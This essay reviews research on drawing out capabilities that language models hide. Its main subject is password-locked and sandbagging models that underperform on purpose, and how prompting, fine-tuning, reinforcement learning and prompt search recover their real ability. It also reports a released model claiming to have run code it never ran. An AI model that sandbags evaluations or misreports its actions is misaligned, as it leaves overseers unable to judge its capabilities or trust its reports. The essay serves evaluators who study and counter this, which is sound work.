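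Few-shot prompting did better than fine-tuning on two Mistral models whose developers had trained the underperformance into the weights. Five examples in the prompt gave 57.8% and 51.4%. LoRA on a few examples gave 39.2% and 21.5%, and full fine-tuning gave 28.2% and 17.8%. Greenblatt and colleagues had written, citing Mosbach and colleagues, that fine-tuning is very rarely less sample-efficient than few-shot prompting. These two models are exceptions, and an evaluator who only fine-tuned them would have badly underestimated them. On two further versions, built to make recovery harder, prompting reached only 27% to 28%, while fine-tuning reached between 29% and 58%.

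The training method accounts for part of the shortfall. Niyigaba and colleagues also tried training only a small set of attention heads. They picked the heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when the model underperformed, and began training with those heads switched off. With the same number of demonstrations, this method scored 52.3% and 51.6% on the two locked models, close to the prompted scores, and varied by less than two points between runs.

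The experimenters chose every method's settings using 400 MMLU questions, so none of these scores comes from four examples alone. An evaluator with only four answers would probably do worse.

### Demonstrations weaker than the model

Evaluators may have to test for abilities that no available expert or model can demonstrate well. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this case using demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older model that often gave wrong answers. The trained models outperformed Llama 7B, an effect researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation, probably because they couldn't fully imitate its mistakes. But they remained below their ceiling, often far below, and adding demonstrations didn't close the gap.

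When Anthropic tested Claude 3 for abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, it fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their result weakens the conclusions from such a test, because the score may reflect the limits of the model that produced the demonstrations.

Correct demonstrations can fall short too. On the task of explaining mistakes in programs, training on the reference explanations left the model well below its ceiling. The model's hidden skill had come from further training on scores, which had made its explanations better than the references. Training on explanations written by the strong version of the model brought the score very close to the ceiling. An evaluator wouldn't normally have those explanations, so ordinary demonstrations may not be enough on such a task, however many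 there are.

Filtering the demonstrations may help when evaluators can check them. For example, an evaluator who can run code can train only on the programs from a weak demonstrator that work. These will mostly solve easier problems, so the method depends on whether training on easy problems brings out the model's ability on hard ones.

Taylor and colleagues warn that training on another model's transcripts could also disrupt the style of working that reasoning models tend to develop for themselves. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training on another model's reasoning can reduce ability. Its evidence is mainly GPQA Diamond scores.

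As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models only on the same kind of weak answers they already gave without the password. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, so training can recover a little of the hidden ability even when the demonstrations are bad. This effect was much smaller than the effect of good demonstrations, and it was strongest with four times as many passes, so it can't explain the main results.

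### Demonstrations from a different subject

An evaluator may also have good demonstrations for only part of the test. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models on 512 demonstrations from one part of a dataset and measured performance on the rest. On MATH, training on a single branch of mathematics or a single level of difficulty worked as well as training on all of them. The result for difficulty is encouraging for anyone relying on a weak demonstrator's answers to easy problems. They also hid a single model's abilities in both code and mathematics, and training on one brought back performance on the other.

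Results on MMLU were more varied. Greenblatt and colleagues divided it into science and engineering, biology and medicine, law and business, and everything else. Demonstrations from one group usually recovered about as much performance on the others as a mixed sample would have, though this varied by group. Giving each subject its own password made little difference, although those locks hid less of the model's ability to begin with. They suggest that answering correctly in general may remain a more prominent pattern in the model than answering correctly in one subject.

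In the UK exercise, transfer between tasks worked on one model and failed on the other. Training Cedar on one GPQA Diamond transcript raised its score on the hacking challenges by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41, to 100%. Oak hid only its hacking ability. Training it on one BIG-Bench Hard transcript raised its BIG-Bench Hard score by 7 points but did not affect its score on the hacking challenges.

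Oak's case shows the limit of the earlier results. In those experiments, the model was locked on every subject that supplied demonstrations, so training had to change how it answered in order to fit them. Oak already answered the BIG-Bench Hard questions normally, so training on the transcript probably did little to change its behaviour on hacking tasks. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a hidden ability on one task by training on others, and needs at least one demonstration for each kind of task in the test.

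If demonstrations of one task improve a model's performance on another, that doesn't show the model was deliberately underperforming, either. Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary model, gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard from a programming transcript, the same gain as from a transcript of that task.

### Are locked models too easy?

Locking a model adds a rule on top of abilities it already has, and a little training may be enough to remove that rule. Abilities that a model fails to show for other reasons could take more data. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that in most of their tasks they had deliberately trained the strong behaviour into the model, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back. They regard their counts as less informative about accidental failures of elicitation than about deliberate ones. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about models that might underperform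 because of their own goals or reasoning, and might adapt to attempts at elicitation.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of the objection on small networks with 18 million parameters, which had to apply a series of functions to four digits. Given "fn3 fn5 | 1 6 1 8", the network had to write 0 9 0 7, the result of the first function, and then 0 0 7 9, the result of applying the second function to that. There were 32 functions, and without the password the locked network treated 16 of them as if they left the digits unchanged. Some networks learned all the functions first and were locked by later training. Others were trained from the beginning on data in which those 16 functions worked only with the password, so the lock developed along with the ability.

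Networks locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to recover as fully. They all recovered eventually, and still needed only a small number of demonstrations. If the same factor held for language models, one long demonstration would become two to four, and a few hundred MMLU answer letters could become a thousand or more. Nobody knows whether it holds, because Greenblatt and colleagues couldn't afford to train large models this way.

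Another of their tests used no password. The model answered mathematics problems well in English but poorly when the same kind of problem was in Spanish with a different notation. It had seen no correct Spanish solutions during locking, yet training on a few was enough to make it solve Spanish problems. The training therefore did more than bring back answers in a form the model had already practised.

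A study from August 2026 looked inside the locks. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, used 11 password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal state, a vector h, when it answered well and when it answered badly, and found the direction v along which the two differed. Then they set the state's position along that direction to the value t* that it has when the model answers well:

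h′ = h − (h · v)v + t*v

The first subtraction removes the current position along v, and the last term adds the new one. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the position was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was given the password. As the experimenters raised the value from −28, accuracy stayed low until it climbed steeply near 31, about 61% of the way to 68. Applying the edit at a few layers recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance across the 11 models, about as much as fine-tuning did. For these locks, the value t* came from runs with the password, so an evaluator without the password can't use the edit directly.

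This kind of lock works much like a single switch, which would explain why so few demonstrations can undo it. Le and colleagues found the same simple structure in models that had learned through rewards, without a password, to underperform. This weakens the objection a little, because the switch isn't unique to passwords. But those models were also deliberately trained to underperform, so the finding doesn't establish what a failure looks like when nobody designed it.

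Abilities hidden because of an instruction may be even easier to recover. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* found that its training methods restored the performance of models instructed to underperform by making them less responsive to instructions in general. It also reports difficulty building trained versions that withstood even weak methods. Reduced responsiveness to instructions could also explain the high scores of the fine-tuned models that Niyigaba and colleagues had instructed to underperform.

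The closest evidence on cases that nobody designed is about behaviours rather than abilities. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines tendencies that nobody deliberately planted in two released models and that ordinary prompts rarely trigger. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes reports having run code that it couldn't have run. A large search by other researchers had found prompts that cause this, but none that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained the model on examples of each behaviour, updating only a random 5% of the LoRA parameters, and divided the resulting score by the score from updating all of them. The ratio was 0.64 for the invented code runs and zero for the other two behaviours.

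Gemma 3 27B tends to express apparent distress in long conversations, and it also learned to do so with fewer trained parameters than it needed to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with birds. Hidden tendencies that arise on their own can thus be easy to elicit, much as locked abilities are. But a tendency to invent results isn't a skill like writing an exploit, and the Gemma runs used 450 examples, far more than one.

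*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* studies abilities in models where nobody had deliberately hidden them. Training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of the performance gap it measured, so bringing out some abilities takes only a tiny change to the weights. This doesn't show that a few examples are enough, because a run that adjusts 100 parameters may still need a large dataset to find the right values.

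Evaluators should therefore treat the counts from locked models as optimistic for abilities hidden in other ways. A large gain after one demonstration shows that the earlier score was too low. If the score doesn't change, the evaluator has learned much less, and should add demonstrations and try other training settings before concluding that the ability is absent.

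## Training on graded tasks when no demonstrations exist

One good transcript was enough to unlock some of the locked models, but for some tasks nobody available can write a good answer. An evaluator may still be able to check one, for example by running a program's tests or seeing whether a model solved a hacking challenge. The model then has to learn from its own attempts, and the scarce data are tasks with a grader. The relevant counts are the number of graded tasks, which take expert time to build, and the number of attempts, which take computing time.

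### Learning from pass or fail

A common version of reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO:

1. Give the model a task and sample several attempts, often eight.
2. Score each attempt 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Change the weights so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less probable.
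5. Repeat with new attempts from the updated model.

Suppose two of the eight attempts pass. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each fail gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

If a model passes a task with probability p, its chance of passing at least once in eight attempts is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. That chance is 57% when p is 0.1, 7.7% when p is 0.01 and 0.8% when p is 0.001. A model that never succeeds gets no signal however long it trains. Demonstrations avoid this problem because they show the model a good answer whatever its success rate.

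### Locked models without demonstrations

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock models with rewards alone, on writing code, on mathematics and on explaining mistakes in programs. The locked models started out imitating the poor answers of the small Pythia-1B. One of the main methods was expert iteration:

1. The model answers 640 problems, once each.
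2. The grader marks the answers, and the experimenters keep the best 64, choosing at random among ties.
3. They fine-tune the model on those 64 answers.
4. They repeat this for 50 rounds, which makes 32,000 attempts.

They also ran 12 rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Each round used two answers to each of 1,100 problems, for a total of 26,400 answers across all rounds. They skipped pairs with equal scores.

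Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on code and on explaining mistakes. They did worse on mathematics, because Pythia-1B is so bad at math that a model imitating it rarely finds a correct solution. When models were locked to produce random tokens, reinforcement learning had no correct outputs to reinforce.

Expert iteration breaks down when the model rarely succeeds. As an example with invented success rates, consider a model that trains each round on the best 64 of 640 attempts. If 10% of attempts are correct, there are about 64 correct answers, enough to make up all the training data. At 1%, about six are correct, and the other 58 training examples are wrong answers picked at random. The model can still improve slowly, because the share of correct answers is ten times higher in the training data than in the attempts. At 0.1%, about half the rounds contain no correct answer.

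Mediocre demonstrations can help a model past this stage. When Greenblatt and colleagues first fine-tuned on a few answers from the larger Pythia 7B, reinforcement learning often reached a high score in fewer steps. Scoring answers more finely than pass or fail also sped up training somewhat. On code, though, the finer score was a rating from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and training on it eventually lowered performance because the highest-rated programs weren't always correct.

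These results probably overstate how well reinforcement learning works. The experimenters first trained the weak model to imitate strong answers, then trained the locked model to imitate the weak model, so some of the locked model's attempts succeeded and could be reinforced. They point out that a model that hides an ability for other reasons might never show it while exploring. They also used over a thousand problems, so an evaluator can't learn from the results how few graded tasks are enough.

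### One task and two million attempts

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, with GRPO on a single geometry problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

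Using fewer tasks did not reduce the number of attempts. Each of the 2,000 training steps used 128 copies of the one problem, with eight attempts at each copy, so the model tried the problem about two million times. Choosing the problem also required data, because Wang and colleagues first trained on all 1,209 candidates to rank them.

The choice of problem mattered less than this suggests. Of 14 problems each used alone for training, 12 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points, and the other two raised it by 18 and 9. The model almost never earned a reward on those two, because one had a wrong answer in the key and the other was too hard.

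Good training problems were ones the model could sometimes solve. In one of the best, about wind pressure on a sail, the answer key lists 12.8, although 12.7 is more accurate. Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8% of samples and 12.8 in 6.3%, so a group of eight attempts had about a 41% chance of containing a rewarded answer.

Training on a single problem from one branch of mathematics improved scores in all the others. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model could already reason this well and that training drew out the ability, since one problem adds almost no knowledge. But learning to finish its answers properly can also raise a model's scores.

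### Ability or answer format

The untrained model put a final answer in the required box in only 60% of its MATH500 responses, and about 40% of its responses ended in repeated text. To measure how much these failures mattered, Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for giving any readable answer, right or wrong. The model scored 65.4% after training on the sail problem with this reward, and 72.8% when the reward required the correct answer. Learning to give a readable answer could therefore account for 29.4 of the 36.8 points gained, or 80%. On the average of six mathematics benchmarks, the share was two thirds.

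A second language model, told to ignore whether answers were boxed, put the untrained model's accuracy at 35.8%, almost the same as the usual grader did. So the usual grader had not simply overlooked correct answers outside the box. The untrained model often failed to reach an answer at all.

Putting the sail problem in the prompt, with a solution that the model had written itself, also worked well. The table shows MATH500 scores in per cent:

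| Model | No example | Four standard examples in the prompt | Sail problem in the prompt | Reinforcement learning on the sail problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.0 | 49.8 | 59.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.0 | 59.2 | 75.4 | 79.2 |

On the larger model, the prompt achieved 24.4 of the 28.2 points that training achieved, without the million attempts that training used. Training still did better on both models, but comparing it only with a prompt containing the four standard examples would have greatly overstated its advantage.

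*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar overlap between prompting and training. On one set of scores, examples in the prompt raised the original model from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that reinforcement learning reached. On another set, prompting reached only 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%. Training most strengthened internal features that respond to operators, paragraph breaks and mathematical markup, which fits the idea that much of the change is in layout.

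The share of a reinforcement learning gain that comes from answer format depends on the model and on how the gain is measured, so no single percentage applies in general. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) attributes 82% of the gain on subjects outside the training data to format in 7-billion-parameter models from one family. That figure did not hold for the only larger pair of models that showed gains. The share also changed with the prompt and with the program that extracts answers from the text.

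Other replies question how widely training on one example works. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment on mathematics and logic, and found that one example worked only where the model was already well suited to the task. The failures elsewhere probably weren't due to short training, since the runs lasted 300 steps and Wang and colleagues' model had made most of its gain by step 60. In *Resource-Efficient Reinforcement for Reasoning Large Language Models via Dynamic One-Shot Policy Refinement* (2026), one example raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 37.8% to 43.5%, while ordinary GRPO reached 49.6%. By contrast, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can improve scores in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects did better still.

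I think the evidence suggests that one-example training mostly draws out what a model can already do, including finishing an answer. But a format problem is easy to find by reading some failed answers, and a better prompt may fix it without training.

### Searching for a prompt with the same grader

Graded tasks can also guide a search for better instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared such a search with GRPO on the same model, Qwen3 8B. Their method, also called GEPA, works as follows:

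1. Run the current prompt on a few training tasks and collect the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages.
2. Have a language model read these and rewrite the instructions.
3. Try the new prompt on the same few tasks, and drop it if the score hasn't improved.
4. Otherwise, score it on a validation set.
5. Choose the next prompt to revise from those that do best on at least one validation task, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach.

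GRPO had 24,000 attempts on every task. Scores are in per cent:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench: following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer: checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA: getting outside help without leaking private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
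| AIME 2025: competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The prompt search won on five of the six tasks with about a sixth as many attempts on average. Most of its attempts only checked prompts on the validation set, and it needed 79 to 737 training attempts to find its best prompts.

GEPA's advantage comes partly from using written comments on what had gone wrong, while GRPO used only a numerical score. The largest gains were on tasks that involve looking up documents, where written instructions can specify what to search for next. On AIME, where instructions can't help as much, GRPO scored six points higher.

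The limit of 24,000 attempts may also have lowered GRPO's scores. Agrawal and colleagues note that other studies use up to hundreds of thousands. In Wang and colleagues' run on the sail problem, the MATH500 score was 53.8% after about 20,000 attempts, 69.8% after 61,000 and 74.0% after 1.9 million, so stopping at 24,000 would have missed about half of the improvement. The tasks and settings differ, so this doesn't show that GRPO would have caught up with GEPA. The comparison between them tests which method does better on a small budget and leaves open which could eventually score higher.

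Prompt search also works on models whose weights the evaluator can't change. It raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed OpenAI model, from 53.0% to 65.2%. But prompted scores can be fragile. Agrawal and colleagues also searched for instructions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at AIME without contradicting the task. Adding irrelevant trivia lowered its score from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder "<final answer>" instead of an answer.

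### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download and fine-tune. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise and at least a million dollars to spend on computing.

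They first trained the model to stop refusing requests by rewarding it for complying. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities stayed about the same. This version is a better baseline than the released model, which scored zero on one set of biology questions only because it refused to answer. With the released model as the baseline, an evaluator could mistake the end of refusals for a gain in knowledge.

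The training data differed between the two domains:

- For biology, they combined public question sets, OpenAI's internal question sets, web-browsing tasks and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors for gpt-oss to find. They describe the data as relatively small in scale but give no total.
- For cybersecurity, they used 264 hacking challenges from school, university and uncategorised competitions. The model worked in a terminal and could browse the web, except for pages that might contain solutions.

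Biology scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it could browse. On the questions the released model had refused, the trained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though it had training data aimed at that skill.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both domains. The trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on average across four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit.

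Training added much less in cybersecurity. The experimenters had kept the professional-level challenges out of training. The score on these rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error, and the score was still below o3's. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

Wallace and colleagues also fine-tuned gpt-oss on demonstrations, using successful transcripts from a forerunner of o3, both in their original wording and after gpt-oss had reworded them. Separately, they had the model choose among several possible next actions at each step. None of these methods added more than four points. Repeated attempts would help more, but Wallace and colleagues estimate that reaching 75% on the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each one.

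The small cybersecurity gain doesn't show that 264 challenges are too few for reinforcement learning in general. The released model had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, and it never refused these challenges, so training could not raise its scores by removing refusals. Web browsing gave it useful information only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. The gain may have been small because the model had little hidden ability to bring out, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data and better tools might have raised the scores.

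METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI adopted nine, including five of the seven on elicitation. One was to train on biology data closer to the protocol test, which led to the set of protocols with inserted errors. The protocol test was particularly important because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not passed the expert baseline.

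OpenAI reports in the model's documentation that the released version did not reach the company's indicative thresholds for "High" capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. METR asked for clear criteria for "High", and OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore compare the trained model with o3, but they can't check how much higher it would have had to score to change the release decision.

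## Dividing a small set of dangerous-capability tasks

The experimenters who tested gpt-oss had hundreds of hacking challenges, enough to train on some and test on others. Another evaluator might have only 150 tasks, all written by experts. The evaluator can't test the model on a task used to train it, because the model may have memorised the answer. Moving tasks into training may raise the fine-tuned score, but it leaves fewer tasks to measure that score with.

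### Margins on 145, 100 and 50 tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have written to test the same skill. For a score s on n independent tasks marked pass or fail, the standard error and the 95% margin are

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n), margin = 1.96 × SE.

If the model's true score is 40%, the standard error on 100 test tasks is √(0.4 × 0.6/100), or 4.9 points. About 19 in 20 such tests would give a score between 30% and 50%, a margin of about 10 points either way. The margin is 8 points with 145 test tasks and 14 points with 50.

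Moving the first tasks into training therefore reduces precision only slightly. Training on 50 tasks instead of five widens the margin by less than two points, while training on 100 instead of 50 widens it by four.

Whether the second step is worthwhile depends on how much the model still has to gain. Suppose that after training on 50 tasks the model scores 8 points below its full ability, and after 100 it scores 4 points below. The typical total error combines this shortfall with the standard error:

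50 training tasks: √(8² + 4.9²) = 9.4 points

100 training tasks: √(4² + 6.9²) = 8.0 points

Here the extra training is worth it. If the second shortfall were 7 points, the total error would be 9.8 and the evaluator would do better to stop at 50. The evaluator can't know the shortfall in advance, but can train on 10, 20 and 40 tasks to see whether the score is still rising. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 gained 17 points between 30 and 150 examples, more than any of these margins.

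An evaluator who can train several models can partly avoid this problem. The evaluator divides the 150 tasks into three groups of 50 and trains three models, each on a different pair of groups, then tests each model on the group left out of its training. Each model trains on only 100 tasks, but all 150 count towards the score. The margin of error is then close to 8 points, or somewhat wider because the training sets overlap. The score is an average over three models, so it describes the training method better than it describes any one model.

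All these margins assume that the tasks are independent. But several tasks might be steps in the same attack or use the same simulated network, so a model that solves one will probably solve the others. If tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, n tasks give about as much information as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of four and a correlation of 0.5, 100 tasks are equivalent to 40 independent ones, and the margin grows from 10 points to 15. Miller found a larger effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, where allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error. Related tasks should also go on the same side of the split, or the training tasks will reveal answers to the test tasks.

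Published margins of error are often too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a reported margin of 10 points should be 17 to 25 points.

### Comparing two methods on the same tasks

To compare a prompt with a fine-tuned model, an evaluator should run both on the same tasks and look at the differences task by task. Only tasks where the two methods get different results help show which is better, because the rest are either easy for both or hard for both.

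Suppose the results on 100 tasks are as follows:

| | Prompt solves it | Prompt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model solves it | 30 | 20 |
| Fine-tuned model fails | 10 | 40 |

The prompt scores 40% and the fine-tuned model 50%, a gain of 10 points, and they disagree on 30% of the tasks. If D is the share of disagreements and d is the gain, the standard error of the gain is

√((D − d²)/n) = √((0.30 − 0.01)/100) = 5.4 points.

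The margin of error is 10.6 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 21 points. If each method had run on its own set of 100 tasks, the margin of error would have been 13.7 points.

An evaluator can work out beforehand how many tasks are enough. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gain of a given size, with a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. For this case Miller's formula becomes

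n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (D − d²)/d² = 7.85 × 0.29/0.01 ≈ 230.

An unpaired comparison would need about 385 tasks for each method. If the methods disagreed on only 15% of tasks, 110 tasks would be enough for a paired comparison.

The same formula shows what each way of dividing 150 tasks can detect, again with 30% disagreement:

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Margin on a score of 40% | Gain detectable with 80% power | Chance of detecting a 10-point gain |
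|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 145 | 8 points | 12 points | 61% |
| 50 | 100 | 10 points | 15 points | 46% |
| 100 | 50 | 14 points | 20 points | 26% |

With 150 tasks, an evaluator will often miss a 10-point advantage, so failing to find a significant difference is poor evidence that the two methods are equally good.

Repeating each task helps when new tasks are hard to produce. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, having both models answer each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Tripling the number of questions would have about the same effect. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, so repeating the test should often help. Miller advises against making the model's answers less random just to steady the score, since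 this changes the behaviour under test and can make the score less precise.

Testing one fine-tuned model repeatedly doesn't measure how much scores vary between training runs. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, scores from full fine-tuning on four examples had a standard deviation of up to 19 points between runs. A claim that fine-tuning beats prompting therefore needs several training runs, even if each model is tested many times.

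### The best of twenty prompts

Evaluators have good reason to try many prompts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body, warns that small differences in wording can produce large differences in scores. But the more prompts an evaluator tries, the more likely one of them is to score well by luck.

Take 20 prompts that are all equally good, with a true score of 40%, and suppose any two of them disagree on 30% of tasks. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The relevant standard deviation is √(D/2n), which leaves out the luck that all the prompts share because they face the same tasks. On 100 tasks, the winner's expected lead over the true score is

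1.87 × √(0.30/200) = 7.2 points.

With 20 prompts and 100 tasks, the best prompt would score about 47% even though none has a true accuracy above 40%, an inflation of about 7 points. With five prompts the inflation is 4.5 points, and with 100 prompts it is nearly 10. Testing the 20 prompts on only 50 tasks would raise the inflation to about 10 points.

Choosing among training runs, learning rates and checkpoints causes the same problem. An evaluator who tries 15 training settings and only one prompt also distorts the comparison between methods, because fine-tuning gets 15 chances at a lucky score. Chance can also affect leaderboard rankings. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of models and corrected for the number of comparisons, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

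The remedy is to retest the winner on tasks that weren't used to choose it. The evaluator might train on 30 tasks, choose among prompts and training settings on 40, and run only the winners on the remaining 80. A final score of 40% would then have a margin of error of about 11 points. Prequential evaluation, which chooses training settings using the training tasks, could free some of the 40 selection tasks. The retest works only once, because if the evaluator changes the prompt after seeing the final results and runs it again, the 80 tasks have become selection tasks too.

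Inflated scores for different models aren't comparable, because the inflation depends on how many setups the evaluator tried. This is a problem even for a safety evaluator who might not mind a score that is too high. An evaluator who wants a cautious figure can retest the best setup and report the margin explicitly, for example by saying that a model that scored 40% on 80 tasks might have a true score of up to 51%.

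### Running both methods for an upper estimate

Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning each give only a lower bound on what a model can do. An evaluator asking how dangerous the model could be can therefore run both and use the higher score, without settling which method is better.

*The Elicitation Game* tested models whose abilities had been deliberately hidden. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, even in models built to resist prompting, but only fine-tuning recovered it on code-writing tasks. In Niyigaba and colleagues' tests, prompting did better than fine-tuning on two of the Mistral models, so neither method is a safe choice on its own.

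Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that fine-tuning can also fail because there are too few examples, or because a model might do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations. A fine-tuned score below the prompted one is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached its limit.

In the table above, at least one of the methods solved 60 of the 100 tasks, more than either solved alone. That figure is relevant to an attacker who could try both and recognise a success. But two attempts with the same prompt would also solve more tasks than one, so the fair comparison is with a single method given the same number of attempts. Reporting only the higher of the two scores also inflates the result, by about two points on 100 tasks when the methods are equally good.

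### Test sets with two tasks and ten pathogens

Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, because detecting a three-point difference takes about 970 questions under assumptions he considers reasonable. Dangerous-capability tests are often far smaller. Intercode CTF, the hacking test in the UK exercise on hidden abilities, has 78 challenges, for example.

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that describes the model's testing, includes some of the smallest:

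- Two long virology tasks, each covering the planning of a complex process from start to finish. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable.
- A DNA-screening test that covers ten pathogens. The model met all five criteria for one of them.
- A virology question set with images, on which the model scored 0.58 and experts had averaged 0.221.

Repeating the two long tasks would show how consistently the model does them, but not how it would do on a third task. If we treat the pathogens as a random sample, one success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 44%. Neither test is large enough to set aside a training set, so an evaluator who wanted to fine-tune would need examples from elsewhere.

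The question set illustrates a different source of error, the software that runs it, which Anthropic had recently updated. Under the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59, so the order reversed. Anthropic doesn't regard these differences as meaningful. It draws its conclusions from the tests together with expert judgement, which is sensible when each test is this small.

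### Paying for demonstrations, or replacing them

Developers don't seem to publish what an expert demonstration costs, but the system card indicates how much effort comparable work takes. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to write a research plan. If a demonstration took one expert 16 hours, 50 demonstrations would take 800 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, they would cost $80,000, excluding the cost of checking the answers.

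Demonstrations cost much less for short tasks. A multiple-choice test has an answer key, so every question comes with a demonstration, though it is only one letter long. A hacking challenge may have an automatic check for success but no written solution. There are three main substitutes for demonstrations that are missing or too expensive.

The first is to train on public tasks that resemble the secret ones, such as old competition problems, and keep nearly all 150 expert tasks for testing. Public tasks can also be used to choose the learning rate and the number of epochs. The gains may not carry over, as with one of the two models in the UK exercise, so a few of the expert tasks are probably worth using for training.

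Another model can write the answers instead, as a Claude model did in that exercise. This costs little, but Greenblatt and colleagues' results show that the tested model can score too low if the model writing the answers is weaker than it.

The last option is to grade the model's own attempts, which Evan Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* suggests for tasks that people can evaluate but can't do themselves. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and the tasks used for training can't be used in the final test. Grading attempts saves experts time on writing answers, but they still have to write the tasks.

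### What developers and evaluators say about fine-tuning

Official guidance consistently recommends that evaluators try hard to bring out a model's abilities, but gives much less detail on how to fine-tune for this purpose.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most explicit. Its tests are meant to approximate everything an attacker could get from the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses, the highest-capability settings and the best available supporting software. The testing effort depends on the access an attacker would have. For example, testers would fine-tune a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model may also require new tests. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had already noted that fine-tuning or tailored prompts might bring out more ability.

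Tying fine-tuning to an attacker's access makes sense for estimating misuse, but it doesn't cover the other reason to fine-tune, that a model may be underperforming on the test. The 2025 framework handles that separately. It calls for either an elicitation method that overcomes deliberate underperformance or a conservative upper bound on the score, but doesn't specify the elicitation method.

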